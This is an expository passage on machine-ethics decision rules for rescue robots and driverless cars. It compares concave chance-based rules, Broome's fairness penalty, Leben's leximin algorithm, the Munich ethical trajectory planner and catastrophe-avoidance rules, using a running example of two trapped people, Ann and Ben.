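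Priority for an identified victim also weakens when everyone else is in danger, which Stefánsson thinks is right for poor countries with high death rates. With square roots, the priority disappears when the other people have a survival chance of 0.25, because adding one expected survivor among them is then worth exactly as much as saving one person from certain death.

### The score for Ann and Ben

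With square roots, Named scores √1 + √0 = 1. Coin scores 2√0.5, or about 1.414, and Together scores 2√*q*. Separate scores 2√*r*, which is also about 1.414 when *r* is 0.5.

| Strength of priority | Named | Coin | Together | Switching point against Named | Switching point against Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (expected survivors) | 1 | 1 | 2*q* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.5 (square root) | 1 | 1.414 | 2√*q* | 0.25 | 0.5 |
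| γ = 0.75 (fourth root) | 1 | 1.682 | 2 × fourth root of *q* | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | minus infinity | −1.386 | 2 ln *q* | 0 | 0.5 |

The rule supports tossing a coin, since every γ above 0 ranks Coin above Named. But it moves away from the guarantee intuition. At *q* = 0.26, the square-root rule ranks Together above Named, even though Together has a 74 per cent chance that both people die and only 0.52 expected survivors. Stronger priority makes this worse. When γ is 0.75, Together ranks above Named even if the jack holds only one time in fifteen.

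Fleurbaey's criterion with square roots also has a switching point of 0.25 against Named, but for a different reason. It penalises the final result in which one person lives and the other dies, so a coin toss makes no difference. The chance-based rule penalises giving Ben no chance. A coin toss gives him one, so that rule's switching point returns to 0.5 when the alternative is Coin.

### Why no curve can produce the guarantee

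No chance-based rule can reproduce the weak form of the guarantee intuition, whatever transform it uses. When *q* is 0.5, Ann and Ben each have a 0.5 chance of survival under both Coin and Together, so any chance-based rule must rank the two options equally, but the weak form ranks Coin higher.

The proof doesn't require the rule to add up the chances, to use a concave transform, or even to treat Ann and Ben alike. If the rule also respects unanimity, it must prefer Together to Coin whenever *q* exceeds 0.5. At *q* = 0.51, it must give up a certain survivor and accept a 49 per cent chance that everybody dies.

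A chance-based rule can protect the certain survivor under Named only by giving up priority for low chances. If *f* is concave, giving two people a 0.5 chance each is at least as good as giving one a chance of 1 and the other 0, so the switching point against Named can't be above 0.5. Raising it above 0.5 requires a curve that gets steeper as chances rise, as in Bovens's formula, which also ranks Named above Coin. A developer who adjusted the curve until the robot preferred Named to Together at *q* = 0.6 would also make it choose Ann outright instead of tossing a coin.

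The gap becomes extreme in large groups. Stefánsson considers a choice between raising one person's survival chance from 0 to almost 1 and raising a million people's chances from 0 to one in a million each. The expected number of survivors is almost the same, but the square-root rule scores the first option at about 1 and the second at 1,000. If the million risks are independent, there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody survives the second option. If all million people live or die together, that chance rises to 99.9999 per cent, and the rule still scores the option at 1,000.

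Stefánsson admits that some people will find what his view implies here counterintuitive. He replies that it is a mistake to ignore tiny benefits merely because they are tiny, when very many people receive them. Anyone who still objects could combine his view with a limit on adding up small benefits. Such a limit may answer the worry that one-in-a-million chances are too small to matter, but it doesn't address the worry that nobody will survive. Stefánsson also mentions that saving someone for certain might take absolute priority over improving low chances. That would add a second consideration to the rule, one that doesn't depend on the curve.

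Research on dividing goods has found a similar gap between expected and final fairness. An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's share. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes an allocation that is envy-free in expectation but has only a 0.0099 probability of being envy-free once the uncertainty resolves. It also describes one that is not envy-free in expectation but has a 0.99 probability of being envy-free in the end. Anyone who wants both kinds of fairness therefore has to check for each separately.

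### Why the rule favours random choices

Under the square-root rule, rescuing Ann scores 1, rescuing Ben scores 1, and tossing a coin between the two scores 1.414. The coin averages each person's chances before the rule takes square roots, and because the square root is concave, the root of an average is at least as large as the average of the roots. An outcome-based rule that maximises expected value scores a lottery at the average of its options' scores, so the lottery can never score higher than the best option.

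Most decision software scores each available action and outputs the one with the highest score. A system that follows a concave chance-based rule would instead have to find the best set of probabilities for its actions, then pick one at random using those probabilities.

The rules can favour a draw even when one option would save more people. Stefánsson imagines five people in two lifeboats, four in one and one in the other, with time to reach only one boat. If *p* is the probability of going to the four, the square-root rule maximises 4√*p* + √(1 − *p*). The best value of *p* is 16/17, or about 0.94, which leaves the lone passenger a chance of about 0.06. This draw scores 4.123, compared with 4 for saving the four outright. The logarithmic rule gives the lone passenger a chance of one in five, which lowers the expected number of survivors from 4 to 3.4. Many people would think that a rescuer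 who is certain to be able to save four should save them.

Stefánsson responds by letting the curve become steeper again close to certainty, so that going from 0.99 to 1 is worth more than going from 0.59 to 0.6. This reduces the lone passenger's share of the lottery, but it also means that the rescuer should sometimes help the safer of two people, which the principle for Ahmed and Bogart ruled out. Stefánsson acknowledges this drawback and doesn't say how steep the curve should become. If it rises too sharply, it also removes the reason to toss a coin for the kidney.

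Randomising can also use up time. Suppose the draw delays the robot, so the rescue works only 60 per cent of the time. Ann and Ben then each have a 0.3 chance of survival, and the square-root score is 1.095, which is still higher than the score of 1 for rescuing Ann immediately. The rule would give up 0.4 expected survivors and accept a 40 per cent chance of saving nobody so that Ben's chance is not zero. That seems a lot to give up for fairness, and how much the rule would give up depends entirely on the curve.

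Stefánsson discusses a similar objection from Eyal. During an air raid, an engineer sees that a streetlamp makes one house an easy target. Switching it off would be expensive, and the bombs would hit another house instead. Stefánsson accepts that there is a moral reason to pay if the bombs would then hit a house at random. He thinks some of the discomfort with this comes from the engineer's part in harming the new victims, but concedes that this may not explain all of it.

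A designer who accepts the rule must also decide what counts as a real chance. If Ann and Ben have equal scores and the software resolves ties alphabetically, it will rescue Ann every time. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a result can be justified to the loser only if it could easily have gone the other way, even when the chances were equal in advance. An alphabetical tie-break fails this condition, even if its designers did not know who would be in the building.

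Stefánsson also requires objective chances, not just ignorance of the result, but a coin can have the kind he means even if physics determines how it lands. He adopts an account by Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer, on which chances come from the system of rules that best balances simplicity, strength and fit with the facts. A good random-number generator would presumably qualify for the same reason as a coin. After the draw, the loser's chance would again be zero and a fresh calculation might recommend another draw, so the robot would have to keep to the first result.

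*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) offers another defence of randomness. It proposes a form of weighted utilitarianism in which the planner's choices are random, and presents this as a way to do what Diamond wanted. The planner doesn't need one fixed social preference, which might suit designers who want a fair draw without a curve for survival chances, but the approach doesn't protect against losing everyone. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that, in a model where goods arrive one at a time, if a randomised method guarantees some level of fairness in every possible result, a non-random method can guarantee the same level. Similarly, in the rescue case, the coin improves Ben's prospects but leaves the worst possible number of survivors at one.

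### The conflict with state dominance

The main objection to preferring Coin comes from comparing it with Named one state at a time. If the coin lands heads, Ann lives and Ben dies under both options. If it lands tails, only Ann lives under Named and only Ben lives under Coin. Since Ann and Ben are alike in every relevant way, these results are equally good. Named is therefore as good as Coin however the coin lands, and state dominance implies that it is at least as good overall. Anyone who ranks Coin higher must reject state dominance or deny that the two tails results are equally good.

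Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, side with the objection, at least for people who think that only well-being matters when choosing policies. They compare a policy that gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, with equal probability, and one that gives each of them 400 for certain. The gamble gives each an expected 450, so a chance-based rule selects it. An outcome-based egalitarian might choose the certain policy because the gamble is sure to put one person 900 units ahead of the other. Adler and Sanchirico accept that this can mean choosing a policy that gives everyone a worse prospect, which violates unanimity. Chance-based egalitarians give up state dominance instead.

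According to Stefánsson, Diamond responded that a closely related principle holds for an individual's choices but not for society's. Adler doubts that this position is stable. If reasoning state by state is right when someone chooses for themselves, there should be some explanation of why it fails for a moral ranking of outcomes.

The philosopher John Broome replies by keeping state dominance and redescribing the outcomes. If the robot chooses Ann outright (Named), Ben dies without having had a chance, and that unfairness is part of the outcome. If the robot tosses a coin (Coin) and Ben loses, he dies after a fair procedure. These outcomes differ, so Coin can be better than Named in every state.

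A simple version subtracts an amount *u* from the number of survivors whenever the robot unfairly denies someone a chance. Named is then worth 1 − *u*, Coin is worth 1, and Together is worth 2*q*. If *u* is 0.5, the switching points are 0.25 against Named and 0.5 against Coin, the same as with square roots. Broome's reply therefore makes the preference for Coin consistent with state dominance, but it supports the guarantee no more than the square-root rule does.

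Counting a lost chance as part of the outcome also risks making state dominance empty, since a similar redescription could remove any violation. Broome's safeguard is to treat outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That blocks arbitrary descriptions, but we must then know whether the preference for Coin is rational before we can apply the test, so state dominance can't help settle the dispute. It is also not obvious that a lost chance belongs in the outcome at all. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* considers Beth, who has a dangerous heart condition that never affects her and that she never learns about. If the risk alone harmed Beth, it is easier to believe that Ben's lack of a chance harms him in addition to his death. Philosophers still disagree about such cases.

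Broome's wider account of fairness makes the guarantee harder to defend. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argues that a utilitarian approach can't adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. According to the passages that *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes, people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount of the good, even if they get none. Together always meets this standard. Coin never does, and it gives the loser only what Lazenby (2014) describes as surrogate satisfaction of a claim. Broome would weigh that surrogate against fairness in the final result, but Lazenby thinks fairness in the result always comes first. On either view, Together's fairness counts in its favour, and someone who prefers Coin has to appeal to the value of saving somebody.

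In reply, Stefánsson keeps the plain description of outcomes and rejects state dominance for social choices. In his example, one person likes risk and another, Bell, dislikes it. A planner can give the risk-lover an even chance of a well-being of 30 or 70 and give Bell 50 for certain, or do the reverse. Both people prefer the arrangement that gives the gamble to the risk-lover. Yet in each state the two arrangements produce the same pair of numbers, 30 and 50 or 70 and 50, with the people swapped. If it doesn't matter who has which number, state dominance requires the planner to be indifferent. Stefánsson thinks the planner should give people what they both want, since nobody would lose by it.

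This is a good argument for allowing exceptions to state dominance, but it doesn't transfer easily to the collapsed building. When life and death are the only results, people want the highest survival chance they can get whatever their attitude to risk, so differing attitudes don't change which option they prefer. Ann and Ben also don't agree on an option, since Ann does better under Named and Ben does better under Coin. Stefánsson answers that once we allow exceptions for differing attitudes, it is hard to see why unequal chances should not also justify them. But the exception for Bell rests on unanimous agreement, while the exception for Ben would have to rest on fairness. The argument removes an obstacle to preferring Coin but doesn't give a separate reason to prefer it.

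It also depends on how we measure well-being. In standard expected utility theory, a person who prefers the gamble to a certain 50 must value its results at more than 50 on average, so 30, 50 and 70 can't be that person's utilities. Stefánsson instead measures well-being by asking which of two exchanges would benefit a person more, with no risk involved. He grants that this measure and the exclusion of unfairness from the outcomes are both modelling choices, and that he has no conclusive argument against Broome's alternative. A robot's designers could therefore either include a penalty for unfairness in the value of each outcome or apply a curve to the survival chances. The robot would make the same choices between Named, Coin and Together with *u* = 0.5 for the penalty or a square root for the curve.

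## Putting the person with the lowest survival chance first

The square-root rule favours the trapped miner, but a large enough gain to other people can outweigh his. *Maximin* instead picks the option whose lowest survival chance is highest, regardless of everyone else's chances.

Leximin differs from maximin only when the lowest chances tie. It then removes one copy of the tied number from each option and compares the next lowest, repeating this until two numbers differ. With chances of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.6), leximin compares 0.5 with 0.6 and picks the second option, even though the first has 1.6 expected survivors and the second has 1.4.

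The tie-break matters for Ann and Ben if the jack is certain to slip (*q* = 0). Ben then has no chance under either Named or Together, so maximin ranks saving Ann equal to letting both die. Leximin also compares Ann's chances, which are 1 under Named and 0 under Together, and selects Named.

### The strongest complaint

The best case for these rules comes from contractualism, the view that an action is right only if we could justify it to each person it affects. We owe that justification to people one at a time, so someone with a poor chance need not accept a high total as justification. The person with the worst chance has the strongest complaint, and raising the lowest chance as far as possible makes that complaint as weak as possible.

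Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, bases his version on the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. Harsanyi used a similar idea to support adding up expected benefits. Leben accepts that a self-interested person should maximise expected value if they know how many people are in each position. In his example, six people can receive 10 units each, or one can receive 120 and the others nothing. Someone equally likely to be any of the six should then choose the unequal arrangement, because its expected value is 20 units rather than 10.

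Leben responds by making the veil thicker, so that it also hides how many people are in each position. Nobody can then work out the odds of ending up with nothing, so he thinks the most self-interested policy is to play safe. He hides the numbers because he thinks complete anonymity secures cooperation by making everyone's interests identical. But Harsanyi's thinner veil also makes everyone's interests identical, since each person has the same chance of each position. It is hard to see why a robot should ignore the information that exactly two people are under the slab.

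The argument from complaints also depends on what makes a complaint strong. Suppose *q* is 0.01. Choosing Together instead of Named raises Ben's chance by one percentage point and lowers Ann's by 99. If the strength of a complaint depends on how much the person loses, Ann's is much stronger, and a rule that minimises the largest loss selects Together only when *q* is above 0.5. The argument supports maximin only if the strength of a complaint depends on how low the person's chance is, however little another option would improve it.

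### Leben's algorithm for driverless cars

Leben first turned this idea into a procedure in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The vehicle estimates each person's survival chance under each action, finds the lowest chance for each action, and takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. The philosopher John Danaher works through a case in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). A car with one passenger can't stop before it reaches four pedestrians. It can brake and hit them, or swerve into a wall.

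| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The algorithm brakes because 0.05 is more than 0.01, even though braking leaves 2.78 fewer expected survivors than swerving. If we swap the two low estimates, it swerves. A rule that counts expected survivors swerves in both cases. According to Danaher, Leben replies that any moral rule will sometimes give counterintuitive results if we follow it consistently. That may be true, but it is no reason to accept this particular result.

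Leben later changed how the algorithm handles ties. His earlier version, which he calls Maximin+, removes every copy of the tied lowest number. If one option gives three people survival chances of (0.3, 0, 0) and another gives them (0, 0.2, 0.8), Maximin+ removes all the zeros, compares 0.3 with 0.2, and picks the first option. Leximin, the later version, removes one zero from each list, compares 0 with 0.2, and picks the second. If the choice is between one certain death and five, Maximin+ chooses at random and leximin saves the five.

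He made the change because Maximin+ does not always prefer an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, whereas leximin does. To see why leximin does, suppose A gives everyone at least as good a chance of survival as B, and gives someone a better one. If we sort each option's chances from lowest to highest, each number in A's list is at least as high as the number in the same place in B's, and at least one is higher. Leximin compares the lists in order, so it chooses A at the first place where they differ. But adding up survival chances also favours A, because A must have the larger total. The proof is therefore a good reason to prefer leximin to Maximin+, but not to prefer it to counting expected survivors.

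The book also changes what the algorithm compares. Leben argues that we should apply leximin to how much each person gains or loses from their starting position. In Stefánsson's case of Ahmed and Bogart, whose chances are 0.5 and 0.667, leximin on the final chances helps Ahmed. Leximin on the gains and losses produces a tie, because one man gains 0.1 and the other gains nothing whichever man the rescuer helps, and a coin toss settles it. A designer who wants to help the person with the lowest chance should therefore use the final chances, as the rest of this section does.

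Who counts as worst placed also depends on what we measure. Leben considers multiplying each person's survival chance by the years of healthy life they have left. Someone with a 0.5 chance and 30 years left then scores 15, and someone with a 0.8 chance and 5 years left scores 4, so the person more likely to survive becomes the worst placed. He thinks a Rawlsian could defend this but is wary of it, partly because it comes close to ranking people by their social value.

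### Any chance for Ben outweighs certainty for Ann

Leximin gives each option for Ann and Ben the following lowest chance. The table sets both *q* and *r* to 0.01.

| Option | Lowest chance | Expected survivors | Probability that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Together, *q* = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Separate, *r* = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

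Leximin ranks Together above Named at any *q* above zero. It would select Together even with a 99 per cent chance that nobody survives, rather than let Ann live for certain and Ben die. Its switching point is 0 against Named and 0.5 against Coin. The comparison of Coin with Together showed that no chance-based rule can reproduce the guarantee intuition. When the alternative is Named, leximin is as far from that intuition as such a rule can be.

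The robot would avoid this result if it treated Coin as one of its options. Leben's algorithm compares individual actions and randomises only if they tie. If the robot can only rescue Ann or rescue Ben, their chances are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it picks one of them at random. If it also has a jack that would save both but works only one time in a hundred, the lowest chances are 0, 0 and 0.01. The robot then uses the jack, and both people almost certainly die, although a coin toss would have given each of them a 50 per cent chance. Like the square-root rule, leximin therefore needs lotteries among its options.

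The rule can also impose large losses on people who would otherwise be fairly safe. Suppose a robot has two ways to rescue three people whose risks are independent.

| Plan | First person | Second person | Third person | Expected survivors | Probability that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.2% |
| B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 69% |

Leximin picks Plan B because 0.11 is more than 0.10. The first person gains one percentage point, and each of the others loses 83.

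The square-root and logarithmic rules both pick Plan A. For a rule in the Atkinson family to pick Plan B, γ has to be about 8.5. At that value, a small gain to someone with a survival chance of 0.10 counts about 200 million times as much as the same gain to someone with a chance of 0.95. It is hard to believe that the first person's complaint is that much stronger. Even if we compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, as a defender of leximin could propose, the second person's complaint about losing 83 points seems stronger than the first person's.

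### When the lowest estimate is wrong

Leximin's choice between Plans A and B depends on a gap of one percentage point. If the first person's true chance under Plan B is 0.09 instead of 0.11, leximin should choose Plan A, which has about 1.65 more expected survivors. If the estimates came from survival rates in past cases, the robot would need about 7,500 comparable cases for each plan before the gap was twice its standard error, and collapsed buildings are unlikely to provide that many.

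A small change to a chance of exactly zero can reverse the choice just as easily. If we assume that Ben is certain to die under Named, leximin prefers Together at *q* = 0.01. If he instead has a 2 per cent chance of freeing himself, the lowest chance under Named is 0.02 and leximin chooses Named.

Estimation errors also make an option look worse when several people's survival chances are close to the lowest. Suppose four pedestrians each have a true chance of 0.05, and the car's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The algorithm uses the lowest of the four estimates, which will be about 0.03 on average. An option that puts only one person at 0.05 does not have this bias.

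One solution is a *tolerance band*, which treats the lowest chances as tied if they differ by less than a set amount and then chooses the option with more expected survivors. A band of two percentage points makes the robot choose Plan A. But a tolerance band can produce circular preferences. Suppose three options give two people survival chances of (0.10, 0.95), (0.115, 0.60) and (0.13, 0.20). The first beats the second and the second beats the third, because the lowest chances in each pair differ by only 1.5 points and the earlier option has more expected survivors. But the third beats the first, because its lowest chance is three points higher.

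Designers can avoid the circle by first finding the highest minimum among all the options, then keeping every option within two points of it. In this example that leaves the second and third options, and the robot picks the second. But if the third option becomes unavailable, the robot switches to the first, even though nothing about the first two has changed. Allowing this two-point range also helps Ann little, because the rule still favors Together over Named whenever *q* is more than 0.02.

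A *mixed objective* is less sensitive to errors. It adds the lowest survival chance, with weight *w*, to the average chance, with weight 1 − *w*. An error of one percentage point can change an option's score by at most one point, so it can reverse a decision only if the two options' scores were already close. The mixed objective chooses Plan A unless *w* is above about 0.98. For Ann and Ben, the switching point against Named is (1 − *w*)/2, or 0.25 if the two weights are equal. The mixed objective therefore avoids leximin's most extreme results, but its switching point against Named never rises above 0.5. The designers also have to choose *w*, and so decide how far everyone else's chances may fall to improve those of the worst-placed person.

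### Keeling's objections

The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Rawls's principles distribute *primary goods*, which are things everyone needs whatever else they want from life. Survival is a primary good, but one of Keeling's objections is that a chance of survival isn't obviously one. If it isn't, the people behind the veil are choosing between gambles, and Leben needs to explain why they should compare gambles by their probabilities.

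This is a problem because maximin was supposed to suit people who can't use probabilities. If we ignored probabilities, the worst result would be death under Named, Coin, Together (unless *q* is 1) and Separate (unless *r* is 1), and maximin would rank all four equally. Leben avoids this tie by using probabilities within each person's position but not between positions. He could reply that a survival chance is a practical measure of someone's health prospects, and that everyone wants a higher one. That seems reasonable, but someone who cares about their chance of surviving if they are Ben would presumably also care how likely they are to be Ben.

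Keeling also uses a standard assumption about rational preferences, called the Archimedean property. On this assumption, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer a gamble between A and C to having B for certain, if the probability of C is small enough. For example, a person might cross town for a better meal despite a tiny risk of dying on the way. Someone following maximin would refuse the trip however small the risk. So if the people behind the veil have ordinary rational preferences, they won't adopt maximin.

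Leben's discussion of air travel strengthens this objection. He cites a year in which 210 of three billion airline passengers died, and says most of us willingly accept that risk for the sake of mobility. His best reply is that passengers know the odds, while people behind the thick veil don't. This reply protects the argument only if there is a good reason to hide the odds. He could instead drop the self-interested chooser and rely on each person's complaint, but then he couldn't claim that self-interest recommends leximin.

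Keeling also points out that, with complete information about survival chances, leximin saves the greater number when the alternative is to save one person. Leben's book accepts this result, but the result fits awkwardly with a veil that hides how many people are in each position. Leben answers that many people suffering equally is worse than one person suffering to the same degree, whoever you turn out to be. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Scanlon for the idea that someone in a larger group can complain if their presence makes no difference to the decision. But the second and third people in the Plan A and Plan B example can make the same complaint, because each loses 83 percentage points and their losses make no difference to leximin's choice.

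Jesse Kirkpatrick raised another criticism in *Slate*, that collision algorithms could steer cars towards motorcyclists who wear helmets because they are more likely to survive. Leben replies that few people would stop wearing helmets for this reason, since ordinary crashes are far more common than dilemmas. He also argues that the car isn't targeting anyone, because its aim is to raise the lowest survival chance. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because the helmet wearer can complain about the extra risk even if nobody intended it. The problem also isn't unique to leximin, since a rule that counts expected survivors can steer cars towards helmeted riders too.

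### The Munich trajectory planner

Later work on automated driving moved from rare dilemmas to the small risks in ordinary traffic. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) made concern for the worst-off one of several aims in a motion planner. Their software, developed at the Technical University of Munich, generates many paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and a model based on US crash data estimates harm from mass, speed, angle and area of impact. The harm model does not use age or gender.

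The planner then sorts the paths. It prefers paths that are physically possible, avoid a collision and keep risk below a maximum acceptable level. Among the paths in the best available category, it chooses the one with the lowest cost and plans again at the next time step. The cost normally includes comfort and progress as well as risk, but if no path meets the standard, only risk counts. The risk part is

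*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*R*

where *B* is the average risk across road users and *E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. *M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1. *R* is a discount for road users who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

Geisslinger and colleagues' maximin term, *M*, ignores the probability of a collision, so it doesn't identify the person with the lowest survival chance. Suppose one path has a 1 per cent chance of causing a cyclist harm of 0.9, and another has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm of 0.5. The cyclist's risk is 0.009 on the first path and 0.25 on the second, but *M* favours the second because 0.5 is less than 0.9. The other terms can outweigh *M*, depending on the weights.

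The published test weighted the principles equally, which causes a problem in the formula. Suppose each death counts as a harm of 1, each person's risk is one minus their survival chance, every weight is 1, and *R* is left out. Named then totals 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, and Together totals 2 − *q* for any *q* below 1, where a lower total is better. Together has the lower total even when *q* is 0 and both people are certain to die, because letting Ann die as well as Ben raises the average risk by 0.5 but removes a difference in risk of 1.

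The same thing can happen with the small risks of ordinary traffic. If the safest road user's risk rises slightly while everyone else's stays the same, the average difference falls by twice as much as the average risk rises. With equal weights and *M* unchanged, the risk cost falls although nobody is safer. To prevent this, *w*₂ must be less than half of *w*₁. Leximin never has this problem, because under it, making Ann worse off doesn't count as an improvement for Ben.

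Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated city, countryside and highway scenarios, some using recorded traffic and others built to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. The other road users didn't react to the vehicle, so the test left out the responsibility term.

The comparison focused on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most risks were close to zero. The ethical planner reduced these risks for everyone compared with the standard version. Compared with the selfish version, it kept the vehicle's own risk similar and significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was less clear in the simulated accidents, where the ethical and selfish versions caused similar harm. Geisslinger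 and colleagues attribute the difference partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. The versions differed in several principles at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the maximin term contributed.

They left the final weights to social agreement and further research. In the dissertation *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Leben helped to examine, Geisslinger (2024) derived weights from a user experiment. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* draws on a different part of Rawls's work and argues that the answers must be acceptable to every reasonable citizen, whatever their moral or religious outlook. This requirement makes it harder to justify installing leximin only because one moral theory recommends it.

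The 2026 planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* also has the vehicle accept slightly more risk so that other road users face less. If a cyclist is in the most danger, leximin favors this exchange as long as the vehicle's occupants don't end up in greater danger than the cyclist was. But it would also let the occupants' risk double to reduce the cyclist's by a tiny amount. To accept the first exchange and refuse the second, a planner has to compare the sizes of the gain and the loss, which leximin doesn't do.

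## Putting extra value on at least one person surviving

Every chance-based rule ranks Coin and Together equally when *q* is 0.5. A rule that prefers Coin must therefore depend on how many people survive in each possible outcome, and it must give more weight to the first survivor than to the second.

The simplest such rule applies a concave function to the number of survivors in each outcome and averages the results, weighted by probability. With the square root, Named and Coin each score 1 and Together scores 1.41*q*, so the rule selects Together over either when *q* is above about 0.71. This reproduces the weak form of the guarantee intuition, but the rule still selects Together at *q* = 0.9.

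Applying the square root to each person's outcome left the choice between Ann and Ben unchanged, but applying it to the total produces catastrophe avoidance. Adler and colleagues prove that a rule of this form avoids catastrophes exactly when its transform of the total is strictly concave. For two people, the proof takes one step. If *h* is the transform, Coin scores *h*(1) and Together at *q* = 0.5 scores the average of *h*(0) and *h*(2). When a function is strictly concave, its value at the midpoint exceeds the average of its values at the two ends, so Coin scores higher. Fleurbaey's criterion also transforms a total, but its function is convex, so it ranks these options the other way round.

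### Avoiding catastrophes and keeping one person alive

Keeney defines catastrophe avoidance by comparing hazards that kill either a fixed number of people or nobody. Someone who avoids catastrophes in his sense prefers a 10 per cent chance of 20 deaths to a 1 per cent chance of 200, although both have two expected deaths. Later economists extended the idea to any *mean-preserving spread*, a change that moves probability towards the extremes without changing the average.

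With only two people, it hardly matters which definition of catastrophe we use. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich show in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017) that if each person's chance stays fixed, the probability that both die, the correlation between their fates and the variance in the number of deaths all rise together. When all chances are 0.5, Coin is the least catastrophic option by all three measures, followed by Separate and then Together.

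In a larger group, avoiding catastrophes and guaranteeing a survivor are different aims. Suppose ten people are trapped. One plan leaves either one or nine alive, with equal probability. Another leaves five alive 98 per cent of the time, nobody alive 1 per cent of the time and all ten alive 1 per cent of the time. Both plans have five expected survivors, but only the first guarantees a survivor. The square-root rule still scores the second plan higher, by 2.22 to 2.00, because under the first there is an even chance that nine people die. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that a decision-maker who avoids catastrophes cares about the second-worst and third-worst outcomes as well as the worst.

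Someone whose only extra concern is that at least one person survives would do better with a *bonus rule*, which scores each outcome by its number of survivors and adds a fixed amount *B* if anyone survives. For any *B* above zero, this rule ranks the first plan higher.

### Families, tasks and doubtful estimates

The most natural reason for such a bonus is that something valuable may continue as long as anyone is left. If Ann and Ben are the last two speakers of a language, one survivor keeps it alive and the second adds much less. Rheinberger and Treich discuss a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares three problems with 200 expected deaths each. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because he thinks losing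 about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

Continuity isn't always a reason to guarantee one survivor, though. If Ann and Ben must have children together for a family line to continue, one survivor is no better for that purpose than none. A single survivor is then worth less than half as much as two, so the rule should favour the gamble. Similarly, a village that needs sixty of its hundred residents to keep going gains little from a guarantee that fifty will survive.

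A more practical reason is that some tasks need at least one survivor. Rheinberger and Treich use the example of the US President and Vice President, who travel separately so that one crash can't kill both. Suppose each flight has a 1 per cent chance of crashing. Taking separate planes cuts the chance that both die from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but nearly doubles the chance that at least one dies, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent. The country accepts the higher chance of losing one of them because it needs somebody to be in charge.

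This reason is convincing, but it doesn't require a special rule. Suppose Ann and Ben both know how to shut a gas valve, and nine neighbours will die unless one of them does. Guaranteeing one survivor then saves ten people, while Together at *q* = 0.9 saves an expected 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. A robot that maximises expected survivors will choose the guaranteed survivor, provided it counts the neighbours. With eight neighbours the two options tie, and with fewer it chooses Together.

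Family ties can be a reason for or against putting extra value on at least one person surviving. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, one of them certainly dies and the other three mourn. If they fly together, each has the same 75 per cent chance of living, but almost nobody in the family faces bereavement. Schelling thinks society should encourage them to take the same plane. If Ann and Ben were a couple, his argument would favour Together over Coin at *q* = 0.5. But if they also had a young child at home, the child would have a strong interest in keeping at least one parent.

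Distrust of the robot's probabilities doesn't by itself justify preferring a certain survivor. If the robot thinks that *q* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, its overall probability is still 0.9. Caution changes the choice only if the robot acts on the low end of the plausible range and, for a rule that counts survivors, only if that low end is below 0.5. If similar jacks held in nine tests out of ten, a standard 95 per cent lower bound for *q* is about 0.61, which still favours the jack. The claim that Ann will surely live if the robot digs her out is also an estimate, and may be no more reliable.

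Doubt does matter when one mistake could affect several people. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, uses an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser in which a doctor could treat 1,000 people with either of two drugs. The first gives each patient an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer each year. The second is 90 per cent likely to be harmless and 10 per cent likely to give everyone a 1 in 100 risk. Each patient's overall risk is the same with either drug, but the standard deviation of the number of cases is about 1 with the first and 3.2 with the second. With the second drug, the patients' outcomes are linked because they all depend on whether the drug is harmful, which nobody knows.

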